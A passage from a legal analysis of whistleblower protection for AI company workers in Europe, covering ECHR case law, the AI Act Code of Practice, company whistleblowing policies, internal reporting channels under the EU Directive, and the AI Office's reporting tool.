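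The Grand Chamber found a violation by twelve votes to five. Another PwC employee had already leaked hundreds of tax rulings, but the European Court of Human Rights held that new information can still benefit an existing debate, and that ordinary taxpayers can understand a tax return more easily than a complex tax ruling. It also accepted Halet's decision to go straight to a journalist. Complaining to his managers would have been pointless, because the practices he objected to were lawful and PwC's normal business.

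In the judgment, the Grand Chamber distinguished three levels of public interest. Information about unlawful conduct carries the most weight, followed by information about lawful but reprehensible conduct, and then information that sparks a debate about whether there is any harm to the public interest. The Grand Chamber described this lowest level in terms of how public authorities function, but added that information of public interest can sometimes concern companies.

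All five dissenters objected to the public-debate level. Four of them argued in a joint opinion that almost anything could fall within it, even a politician's health or bank balance, and that neither whistleblowers nor prosecutors could know in advance what Article 10 protects. They also thought the new level undermined professional secrecy and that the majority did not need it, since Halet had reported reprehensible conduct. They considered it unfair to find a violation when the Luxembourg judges had faithfully applied the criteria as they stood at the time.

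The dissenters were right about the uncertainty, because a worker whose only ground for disclosure is that the subject is controversial cannot safely predict the result. But the dissenters did not object to protecting reports of lawful but reprehensible conduct, so that part of *Halet* has broader agreement. By contrast, Foegle (2023) argued in *New Wine in Old Bottles* that the judgment still does not give whistleblowers a safe way to speak out.

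### A warning about a chemical factory

*Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) may be the European Court of Human Rights case closest to an AI safety warning. Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at a mostly privately owned chemical factory. From 2006 he told managers that the factory was mishandling a chemical by-product, and he proposed turning it into paint. In April 2010 he told a newspaper that 1,000 tons of the substance could catch fire at any moment. He also complained about salaries and called the factory "a zoo". The factory dismissed him without notice, and the Armenian courts eventually ruled that he had revealed commercial secrets.

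The Strasbourg court unanimously found a violation. The Armenian courts had not considered the public interest in the danger, Aghajanyan's motives, his earlier warnings, any harm to the factory or whether a milder penalty would have been enough. The judgment did not depend on whether the storage was illegal. According to press reports that Aghajanyan submitted, an explosion and fire occurred in 2017 in the facility where the factory had kept the substance.

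The case helps AI workers but has limits as a precedent. The judges criticised the Armenian courts' reasoning but did not carry out the full balancing exercise themselves. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a case-law summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists the judgment among related cases in which the judges did not decide whether whistleblowing was at issue. Voorhoof (2024), in *European Court of Human Rights*, treats it as a judgment on free speech at work and between private parties. Miñarro Yanini (2025), in *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities*, a commentary on the case, calls the general right to free expression "a solution, but not the appropriate one" for employees who report such risks.

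The European Court of Human Rights rejected an employee's claim in an older French case, *Bathellier v. France* (2010). He worked for the energy company EDF-GDF and had written to the prefect, the state's local representative, about dilapidated electricity networks and the risk to public safety. According to the Court's factsheet, his claim failed partly because he had exaggerated and brought in personal considerations. The way someone reports a public safety risk can therefore affect whether the Convention protects them.

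### Applying the criteria to the lawful-risk case

Suppose the safety researcher in the lawful-risk case works in Munich. She objects to the release because the safeguards against biological-weapons misuse sometimes fail. Her managers overrule her, and she sends the test results to the AI Office. The company dismisses her without notice.

**Available channels.** This criterion favours her, because she told her managers first and then a public authority that supervises the company. The AI Office can also act on the problem, even if the company has broken no rule.

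If she had gone to a newspaper instead, she could have cited *Halet*, because releasing models is her employer's normal business and this release was lawful. But her case differs in that the AI Office had no part in her company's decision, while the Luxembourg tax authorities had agreed to the kind of arrangements that LuxLeaks exposed. A court might therefore expect her to try the AI Office before the press. The Directive has its own conditions for going public.

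**Public interest.** A danger of mass casualties is clearly a matter of public interest, and the court does not limit that interest to one country. It is less clear how much weight the court would give her information. The company would argue that a documented decision, taken in line with the AI Act, is not reprehensible. She could answer that the court found both understaffing in a nursing home and lawful tax avoidance serious enough.

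Her case would be much stronger if the company had told customers that the safeguards were robust, or had released the model early to beat a competitor. Without something like this, a court might see only a controversy between experts. It is also unclear whether the public-debate level covers a private company's decision about a product. She could argue that her information qualifies because the test results help the public judge whether the AI Act and its regulators are working.

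**Authenticity.** The researcher claims that the safeguards failed in one attempt in fifty, which she can check, and predicts that someone could use the model to cause a disaster, which she cannot prove. Under the Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation, which the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Gawlik*, whistleblowers should not lose protection solely because a threat has not materialised, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was accurate.

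A court could therefore ask whether a careful person with her expertise and access could have reached her conclusion, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. After *Gawlik*, she should read the full evaluation and not just a summary. If she relies on the summary and the full version shows that the answers that slipped past the safeguards were useless to a novice, she has made the same mistake as the doctor in that case. She should also mention serious evidence against her view, such as an outside biologist's opinion that the model adds little to what is already online.

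None of these cases involved a small chance of an enormous disaster. A court could let the severity of the harm make up for its low probability, as the AI Act's definition of risk does. This is sensible up to a point, but without a limit, almost any speculation about human extinction would outweigh almost any harm to a company. Test results, or the company's own estimate of the danger, are more likely to persuade a court than a worker's own estimate is.

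**Good faith.** Her motives count under the Convention, although they are irrelevant under the Directive. Wanting stricter rules for AI does not count as seeking personal advantage. Her case would be weaker if she had sold the information, timed the disclosure to help a competitor that had offered her a job, or used it mainly to attack a manager who had refused her a promotion. The registry's summary mentions a British prison officer who lost his case after selling information to a journalist.

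**Detriment.** The company might show that its valuation fell after the report became known. A court would take this into account but would want evidence of how large and lasting the loss was. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the leak had damaged PwC's reputation but found no sign of longer-term damage, because the firm grew after one difficult year. It also criticised the Luxembourg court for describing the harm only in general terms. The researcher could add that a loss deserves less weight if investors valued the company less because they had learned something true about its product than if they had believed a false rumour. No judgment described here settles that point.

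The security risk is a bigger problem for her if she goes public. *Halet* requires courts to consider harm to the public as well as to the employer, and Article 10 lists public safety and the prevention of crime as reasons for restricting expression. If she published the prompts that defeat the safeguards, she might cause the harm she was warning about. She could instead publish the failure rate and the general type of misuse, and give the technical details only to the AI Office. Sending the documents there carries far less risk, although the company may still object that they contain trade secrets.

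**Severity of the sanction.** Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in employment law, so this criterion favours her. A formal warning would be easier for the company to justify. But even a small penalty can violate Article 10, as Halet's €1,000 fine did, particularly if it is added to a dismissal.

Her report to the AI Office has a good chance of protection if she checked the results and described them fairly. Protection would be less certain if she had given the same results to a newspaper, and unlikely if she had published working attack prompts.

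### The limits of a Strasbourg claim

In Strasbourg, the researcher's case would be against Germany, not her employer. The court can find a violation and order the state to pay compensation, but it cannot order an AI company to do anything. The compensation may also be small. Aghajanyan claimed almost €16,000 in lost salary but received only €4,500, for non-financial harm. Guja got his job back after his first judgment, but his employer dismissed him again ten days later. In a second judgment, in 2018, the court found that this dismissal was also a violation.

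A worker must first take her case through the national courts, then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. She should raise freedom of expression from the start, though the European Court of Human Rights was lenient about this in *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024). The applicant had sent his former employer an internal report alleging corruption by a colleague, who won damages so large that the authorities seized the applicant's flat and car. He had not specifically claimed a whistleblower's protection in the Armenian courts, but the Court found it enough that his arguments there matched the criteria. He reached a friendly settlement on compensation more than 13 years after sending the report (*Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia*, 2025).

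Long delays are common. Heinisch and Gawlik each waited more than six years from dismissal to judgment, Halet more than eight and Aghajanyan more than fourteen. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023) put Halet's whole legal battle at more than ten years. By the time an AI researcher won such a case, the model she had warned about would be long obsolete.

The court also gives national judges some leeway. If they have weighed the interests carefully under its criteria, it needs strong reasons to replace their view with its own. It has deliberately never defined "whistleblower", and it decides each case on its facts. It can therefore protect people who report dangers that no legislator has foreseen, but workers deciding whether to speak have little certainty that they will be protected.

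### Using the same standard in national courts

For most workers, the Convention is more useful in a national court than at the European Court of Human Rights, because in a national court they can still get their job back or settle with their employer. In Luxembourg, the appeal court that convicted Halet accepted that Article 10 could override national criminal law. It also acquitted his colleague, who had leaked the tax rulings, on the charge of passing them to the journalist. Liechtenstein's Constitutional Court applied the *Heinisch* criteria to Gawlik's dismissal, even though private law governed his employment.

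In Germany, the Convention has the rank of a federal statute, and courts also use it to interpret constitutional rights. The researcher can rely on it in a dismissal case, because under the Civil Code an employer needs a "compelling reason" to dismiss someone without notice, and the court must weigh both sides' interests. Her lawyer can ask the labour court to weigh them using the *Guja* criteria. She may therefore win even though the whistleblower statute does not cover her report. But she would not automatically get the statute's other advantages, and she would find it harder to use Article 10 against subtler retaliation, such as being passed over for promotion.

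Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, this right has at least the same meaning and scope as Article 10 of the Convention, so the Strasbourg criteria apply to it too. According to its recitals, which cite both articles, the Directive draws on the Strasbourg case law. Relying on the Charter has a procedural advantage, because a national judge can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret it while the case is under way.

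The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. A worker who reports a breach of the AI Act can rely on the Charter when a court interprets the national law that transposes the Directive, but a worker who reports a lawful risk may not be able to, even in a country whose statute covers such reports. In *TSN and AKT* (2019), a case about annual leave, the Court of Justice held that the Charter did not apply to national rules that gave workers more than a directive's minimum. The same reasoning could mean that the Charter does not apply to the parts of Irish and French law that protect reports of lawful risks.

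The researcher could argue that her case involves EU law, because it depends on what Article 55 of the AI Act requires. This argument is stronger if her employer sues her for revealing trade secrets, since national trade secret rules implement an EU directive. Even then, it is uncertain whether she could enforce Article 11 of the Charter directly against a private company. The Court of Justice has allowed this for some Charter rights, such as paid annual leave, but does not appear to have settled it for freedom of expression. If the risk she reported was lawful, her lawyer should argue Article 10 of the Convention first and add the Charter where EU law is clearly involved.

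## What does the Code of Practice promise AI workers?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including not retaliating against people who tell authorities about systemic risks. Because it refers to risks instead of breaches, this wording fits reports of risks that don't involve a breach of law. But a worker probably can't enforce the Code in court. Some companies promise more in their own whistleblowing policies, and a worker may find those easier to use against an employer.

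### What Measure 8.3 asks of companies

The relevant text is Measure 8.3, part of the Code's Commitment 8 on responsibility for systemic risk. In Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the measure begins with a general promise that signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise to take appropriate steps so that the people who manage systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it.

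The Code gives seven examples of indicators. Some are about management: leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and those who assess the risk are independent enough to do it honestly. The rest matter more to potential whistleblowers.

In anonymous surveys, staff should say that they are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know how to do so. Staff should also actively use internal reporting channels, and the company should act on reports appropriately. These two indicators work best together. If a channel receives no reports, an anonymous survey can help show whether the company has few problems or its staff are afraid.

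The measure also mentions telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it readily available, "such as by publishing it on their website". Publishing on a website is only an example, so an intranet page might be enough for current employees. But it would be little use to former staff or suppliers, and outsiders could not check the policy's terms.

The last indicator is not retaliating "in any form" against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks. Its examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment.

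### How the wording differs from the Directive

| Point | The Directive | Non-retaliation indicator in Measure 8.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Breaches of covered EU law | Systemic risks from the company's own models |
| Recipient | The organisation, a competent authority or, under stricter conditions, the public | Competent authorities, and possibly the public |
| State of mind | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |

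The difference in subject helps the researcher in the lawful-risk case, because any test results she sends to the AI Office are information about a systemic risk, whether or not the company broke a rule. The chapter also covers a model's development before release, so a worker worried about an unreleased model has a better argument under the Code than under the Directive.

The Code is narrower in other respects. It does not cover a report that a company ignored its copyright duties, because that is not a systemic risk. The information must also come from work "performed for the Signatory". An outside evaluator the company hired would qualify, but a job applicant probably would not.

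It is harder to tell who must receive the information for a worker to be protected, because the text protects a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities. Nobody publishes information to an authority, so "publishing" seems redundant unless it covers going public. But the Code sets no conditions for going public, so this reading would protect even someone who publishes working attack prompts, which its drafters are unlikely to have wanted. Summaries by METR and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, mention only reports to authorities. Relying on the wider reading would therefore be risky for a worker.

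The indicator does not mention retaliation against people who report internally, which is a significant gap. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The figure is high partly because many people report internally first, but it shows that internal reporters need protection too. A company that punished them would still do badly on other indicators, such as whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

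The Code also sets a lower bar for what a worker must believe. An engineer who thinks her company follows every rule, but that the rules are too weak, could struggle to rely on the Directive. Under the Code, she needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. That standard is easy to meet for test results but harder for a prediction of disaster, so she should report the results as facts and the prediction as her opinion.

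### Are the indicators binding?

Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, but the seven indicators it lists are examples. The list ends with "and/or", which suggests that a company can have a healthy risk culture without meeting all of them. Under Measure 8.1, a company that follows all the listed arrangements, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption, so a company could meet every indicator and still have an unhealthy culture.

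METR describes non-retaliation as an example of how to promote a healthy culture, but also says signatories "commit to" informing workers about their policy every year. The second statement goes further than the Code's text.

The European Commission's October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8 covers Measure 8.3 in less depth than Measure 8.1, but describes Measure 8.3's general undertakings as requirements. The Commission considers both the ordinary meaning of the words and the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect.

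Measure 8.3 calls its indicators "examples", and the ordinary meaning of that word favours the company. But the measure would have little practical effect if a signatory could ignore all the indicators. A company could reasonably defend reminding staff of its policy every eighteen months instead of every year. If it dismissed a researcher for warning the AI Office, however, it would find it very hard to argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture, even if it had published an excellent policy.

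### Can a worker enforce the Code?

A worker probably has no claim based on the Code alone. Companies join by sending a signed form to the Commission, not by making an agreement with their staff. One of the Code's stated objectives is to let the AI Office assess the compliance of providers that rely on the Code (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). That objective does not give workers a remedy.

The AI Office can put pressure on a company through its power to request information. It could ask what happened to an evaluator who raised a concern. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has similarly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents.

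Punishing a company for retaliation is harder, because Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention risk culture or the treatment of whistleblowers. The Commission would have to connect the retaliation to a failure to assess or mitigate risk. For example, it could do so if a company dismissed its only biosecurity evaluator and then released a model without the tests she had planned. A fine would not give her back her job or compensate her.

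In a statement published with the final text, the people who led the chapter's drafting named whistleblower protection as one of the remaining legal gaps. The chapter's recitals also leave obligations under the Directive unchanged, so a company cannot use the Code to offer less protection than the law requires.

California gives some workers a legal right to protection, whereas the Code mentions such protection only as an example. According to METR, the state's 2025 law SB 53 protects California-based staff responsible for managing risk if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not be unlawful. Large developers that break their own published safety frameworks can also be fined up to $1 million per violation.

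### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company on this list has not necessarily accepted Measure 8.3, which is in the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk, and according to the Commission's General FAQ, signing it is optional for providers that neither develop such models nor intend to.

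xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Measure 8.3 applies to it as fully as to OpenAI. It must show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties in other ways. A company that signed only the other two chapters would have made no promise about risk culture.

Meta, which has signed none of the chapters, can comply with Article 55 by other means, which need not include a promise to whistleblowers. The Commission can no longer extend the Code to Meta. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". Meta's staff in the EU still have whatever protection the Directive, national law and the Convention give them.

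### What companies' own policies promise

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, goes further than the Code. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include emerging risks from new capabilities and insufficient mitigations for known misuse. The policy prohibits retaliation against people who report internally and states that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first.

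The policy covers safety risks that break no law. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. European staff can report such risks too. The EU appendix mentions potential breaches of EU law, but that clause concerns misconduct, not AI safety concerns, and the appendix supplements the main policy. The appendix also refers to the limited circumstances in which EU law may protect public disclosure.

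OpenAI's policy is weaker on what happens after a safety report. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee, but the company does not treat this as a formal investigation. The team may conclude only that the right people made the decision. That is sensible for a technical disagreement, but it could disappoint a researcher who believes those people were wrong. The policy also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, whereas the Code lists negative evaluations as an example of retaliation. A worker who receives a poor review after reporting a concern may therefore have to show that the review was not honest.

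Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI says it covers suspected noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes as its framework for managing potential catastrophic risks. Staff can report anonymously to the officer responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns that officer. The company also commits to monitoring and reviewing how the policy works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers.

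However, if the company followed its framework, a researcher who thinks the framework itself allows too much risk has no noncompliance to report. This policy would not clearly protect her, although one of Anthropic's unpublished policies might.

In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. In a survey response reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Not publishing a policy does not by itself breach the Code, but it means outsiders cannot judge the protection a company offers.

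Independent assessments suggest that most companies still have much to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. It rated the commitments of Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, as arguably the strongest on encouraging staff to speak up. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) found that none of eight companies promised to monitor for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the company may check on the whistleblower 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, which is too soon to tell whether they have been passed over for promotion.

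In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on governance and accountability. The best received a B and four received an F. This category is broader than whistleblowing, so the grades are only a rough guide to it. Mistral, which signed the Code, came last overall, but its staff in France may have better legal protection than staff at higher-ranked American companies because French law covers reports of threats to the general interest.

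A company's own policy may be more useful in court than the Code, because the company addresses it to its workers. In Germany, an employer's general promise to its staff can become part of their employment contracts, and French courts can also hold employers to such promises. A promise that workers "are protected from Retaliation" might create a right, but a statement that the company values openness is unlikely to. Companies can revise their policies, so it helps workers to keep a copy of the version in force when they report.

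The policy could help the researcher in Munich challenge her dismissal even if it is not part of her contract. Under the Strasbourg criteria, her employer would normally argue that she breached her duty of loyalty by going to the AI Office. That argument would be much weaker if the company had told her in writing that she was free to do so.

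## What internal reporting channel must an AI company have?

Under Articles 7 to 9 of the Directive, member states must ensure that companies with 50 or more workers set up an internal channel for reporting breaches, keep reporting persons' identities confidential, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The person who handles the reports does not need to know anything about AI. A worker may also report directly to an authority without using the internal channel. Companies can choose whether to adopt a separate policy on raising concerns.

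### Who must have a channel

Article 8 applies to each private "legal entity" with 50 or more workers. The European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021) explain that this means an entity with its own legal personality, so a developer's Irish and German subsidiaries count separately. To count workers, the Commission refers to the EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, which counts part-time workers as fractions of a full-time worker.

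The threshold depends on staff numbers, regardless of how dangerous the company's products are. A company with 60 staff that sells scheduling software needs a reporting channel, but a start-up with 35 people does not, even if it trains a model with systemic risk on rented computing power. Article 55 of the AI Act would still apply to that start-up in full.

Some companies below the size threshold still need a channel. Freshfields notes that the threshold does not apply to most financial services firms. This exception covers companies subject to laws listed in certain parts of the Directive's Annex. The Annex omits the AI Act, so being an AI developer does not trigger the exception. Member states can also require channels at smaller companies after assessing the risks of their activities, particularly to the environment and public health. That power would suit small developers of systemic-risk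 models.

Small EU offices of large American developers can fall below the threshold too. If a developer with 5,000 employees has only 20 in its French subsidiary, the subsidiary needs no channel. The duty is less clear if those 20 people work directly for the American company through a branch. The legal entity then has thousands of workers, and the Directive does not specify where workers must be located to count. National law may count only local staff. The law firm Reed Smith, for example, describes the German duty as covering companies with 50 or more employees in Germany.

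Article 8 requires a company to open its channel to its own workers. The company may choose to include contractors, shareholders, suppliers' staff and former workers, but the article does not mention job applicants. An outside red-teamer may therefore have no internal channel to use, but she can report to an authority instead, as can the staff of a company without a channel.

### One report from start to finish

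Suppose an engineer at a developer's Irish subsidiary, which has 300 workers, reports that nobody has done the adversarial testing required for a model with systemic risk. The company plans to release the model on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 12 January 2027 | The engineer reports in writing or by phone, depending on what the channel offers. She can also ask for a meeting in person. |
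| By 19 January | The company acknowledges the report. |
| January to April | An impartial person or department follows up diligently, stays in contact with her and asks for more information if necessary. |
| 1 March | The company releases the model, unless it decides to wait. |
| By 15 April | The company gives her feedback, if it acknowledged the report on 15 January. |
| By 19 April | The company gives her feedback, if it never acknowledged the report. |

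Feedback means telling the whistleblower what the company has done or plans to do about the report, and why. The company can close the case for lack of evidence. Under recital 58, a company that is still deciding what to do after three months should tell her so and say what further feedback will follow.

The three-month limit suits an investigation into past fraud better than a warning about a release. In this example, the company could release the model six weeks before it must give the engineer feedback. Ignoring an urgent warning until after the launch would hardly count as diligent follow-up, but the Directive does not require the company to delay the release. The engineer does not have to wait for feedback before she contacts an authority.

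Only staff authorised to handle reports may learn a whistleblower's identity, unless the whistleblower explicitly agrees or a legal exception applies, for example for an official investigation. The company must also explain how to report to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies. A developer of general-purpose models should include the AI Office in that information.

The European Commission found in 2024 that most member states had transposed parts of Article 9 incorrectly, including the time limit for acknowledging a report, so workers may need to check the deadlines in their national law.

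### Reporting inside or outside

The Directive tells member states to encourage workers to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. But Article 10 lets workers go directly to an authority. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/5992*, a bill for the German whistleblower statute, describes internal and external channels as equal routes that workers can choose between freely. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, objected that the government's draft lacked the incentives for internal reporting that the Directive calls for. By contrast, the Commission found in 2024 that several member states wrongly require an internal report first or allow direct external reports only in certain circumstances.

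An internal report can be the quickest way to solve a problem. An evaluation team might run a missing test within days, while an authority would first have to request and interpret the records. Reporting internally also keeps sensitive technical details inside the company. If a worker later relies on the Convention, an internal report helps her show that she gave her employer a chance to act.

But reporting internally also alerts the company that someone knows. Managers may guess who made the report, or alter the records before an authority asks for them. NEIWA warns that too much emphasis on internal channels can delay the exposure of serious wrongdoing, and that many companies have channels their employees do not trust. It makes sense to report internally first if a team has probably just forgotten a test, but an engineer whose manager has told the team to delete failed results has good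 reason to go straight to an authority.

A worker who reports internally should use the official channel, because telling her manager may not be enough to protect her. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright concludes that German law does not protect someone who reports only to the human resources department or the works council, and says it is unclear whether a later report to the proper office would help.

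This may be stricter than the Directive allows. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information on breaches "within a legal entity". However, Article 6 also requires the report to follow Article 7, which concerns official channels. An engineer in Munich who has already warned his manager should send the same information to the reporting office before a dispute begins, and keep the acknowledgement.

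### What the channel need not offer

Article 9 of the Whistleblower Directive requires a "competent" person or department to follow up on reports. "Competent" here means having the authority to follow up, and doesn't require the ability to judge the technical issue. A company lawyer with no training in machine learning could handle a report that a biosecurity test was badly designed. The lawyer can consult an expert, but in a small team this may reveal who made the report. An engineer making such a report can reduce the problem by starting with facts that a non-specialist can check, such as a planned test with no recorded result, and by suggesting an expert outside her team.

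The handler must be impartial, and under recital 56 their role should ensure independence and avoid conflicts of interest. But under the same recital, the handler in a smaller company may be the chief financial officer, the head of human resources or a board member. The Directive therefore does not require independence from senior management, and the handler may answer to the chief executive who approved the release. But a handler who took part in the release decision would not be impartial about it.

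The channel does not have to accept anonymous reports unless national law requires it. The European Commission found in 2024 that around half of the national laws regulated such reports, and that most of those required authorities, or everyone who runs a channel, to accept them. Where a state requires acceptance, the usual duties to acknowledge the report, follow it up and give feedback apply. Anonymity need not prevent a proper investigation. The Commission told national experts in 2021 that current technology allows handlers to put questions to someone whose name they do not know. NEIWA wants the EU to make acceptance compulsory in every member state.

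### One channel for the group or one for each subsidiary?

Many multinationals run a single hotline for the whole group, and in 2021 they tried to persuade the Commission that this was enough. Reed Smith (2021) understood that companies including Nokia, Unilever and Volkswagen were lobbying for a centralised system. The business associations BusinessEurope and EuropeanIssuers also published a joint statement on the advantages of a group solution, *Transposition of the whistle-blower protection directive* (2021).

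The European Commission (2021) said in a letter of 29 June 2021 that Article 8(3) "leaves no room for interpretation". Every legal entity with 50 or more workers needs its own channel, even if it belongs to a group. The Commission's experts justified this by saying that channels work better when they are close to the whistleblower, according to Clifford Chance's *Is this the end of group-wide whistleblower systems and central investigations?* (2021). A group may also keep a central hotline, and workers can then choose which channel to use.

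The companies objected that people are easier to identify in a small subsidiary and that local managers may be involved in the wrongdoing. The Commission answered that local channels must be confidential, and that a worker who distrusts local managers can turn to the parent company or an authority.

The companies also argued that a central team would treat similar cases consistently and notice patterns across subsidiaries. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Commission thinks group companies can achieve consistency by training staff and sharing knowledge. The Commission also considered that the Directive had already taken into account the cost of many separate channels. Morrison Foerster's *The European Commission Expert Group’s Requirement for Local Hotlines* says that a central hotline can be just as accessible as a local one.

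That may well be true, but the Directive's wording supports the Commission's interpretation. Article 8(6) lets companies with 50 to 249 workers share resources for receiving and investigating reports, which would be largely pointless if groups of any size could already do so. Companies can cite Article 8(5), which allows a third party to run a channel, but the Commission takes "third party" to mean an outside firm with no link to the company. The examples in recital 54, such as external counsel and auditors, mostly fit that interpretation.

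Germany took the companies' side. Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a "group privilege" in German law that lets one group company run an independent and confidential reporting office for the others, while each subsidiary remains responsible for dealing with its own breaches. Ebner Stolz (2024) explains that the office must accept reports in the subsidiary's working language and must not make reporting harder. In Romania, Peterka Partners advise that subsidiaries have no such exemption. The Commission concluded in 2024 that a few member states had wrongly allowed channels at group level only. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the issue.

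For an American AI developer with three EU subsidiaries, the Commission's position would work as follows.

| Subsidiary | What the Commission's position requires |
| --- | --- |
| Dublin, 300 workers | Its own channel, which an outside firm may run but the parent may not |
| Munich, 80 workers | Its own channel, though the parent may investigate if the reporting person knows this and does not object (German law allows a central office instead) |
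| Paris, 20 workers | No channel |

Many AI safety reports will concern the parent company's decisions. If the engineer in Dublin reports that headquarters in San Francisco skipped a risk assessment, her local managers may have no power to order one. Under the Commission's letter, the local handler should tell her this and ask whether she agrees to pass the facts to the parent. If she refuses, she can withdraw the internal report and go to an authority. The local channel gives her some control over who learns of her concern.

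She can also use the parent's hotline from the start. The Commission told national experts that workers who do this are protected if the subsidiary also has its own channel. Protection is less certain for a worker in the Paris office, which has no channel, if she reports only to the American parent, so an external report is safer for her.

### Providers with no EU establishment

An AI provider with no EU establishment probably has no duty to run an internal reporting channel, even though the AI Act applies to foreign providers. Article 8 of the Directive requires member states to make legal entities set up channels, and national laws generally impose this duty on employers in their own territory. Article 87 of the AI Act does not add a duty for providers. Non-EU providers of general-purpose models must generally appoint an authorised representative in the EU, but the representative's role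 is to keep documents and deal with the authorities, not to receive reports from the provider's staff.

The best argument that the duty could apply to a company outside the EU comes from recital 48, which bases the duty of companies with 50 or more workers on "their obligation to collect VAT". A Californian developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to consumers in the EU has to collect VAT there. But Article 8 does not mention VAT, and a national authority would struggle to inspect a channel in San Francisco.

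A researcher in Lisbon who works remotely for such a developer may therefore have legal protection from retaliation, but the developer may not have to provide an internal reporting channel. It may have set one up voluntarily or promised one by signing the Code, and recital 47 encourages workers to use voluntary channels. Reporting externally is safer, because recital 51 expressly supports protection for people who go to an authority when their company has no internal channel.

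## Which authorities receive reports of AI Act breaches?

A worker who reports an AI Act breach outside her company can go to the AI Office or to a national authority. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, most systems that developers build on their own models, and AI in the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Directive protects her equally in both cases, but gaps in her national law may make her protection unequal.

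### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They can also use a secure inbox to follow the progress of their report and answer questions without giving their names.

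According to eucrim, the AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Article 11 of the Directive sets similar deadlines for national authorities, but they have seven calendar days to acknowledge a report and no separate deadline for deciding whether they are competent.

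Three dedicated staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI, and the AI Office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers the AI Office's reporting tool better than other EU-level channels because the office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI is not neutral, since it advised on the tool's policies, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

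A whistleblower's identity is harder to protect once an investigation starts, because the company has a right to defend itself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the privacy rules of another AI Office channel, for businesses that complain about model providers. Under those rules, the accused company can get access to the file, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

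The Commission is also drafting procedural rules for cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. For now, a whistleblower would be prudent to assume that her employer may eventually see some of what she sends. If only four people had access to a document, attaching it could identify her, so she could tell officials what to ask for instead.

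### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, neither of which accepts anonymous complaints.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | People professionally connected to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model |
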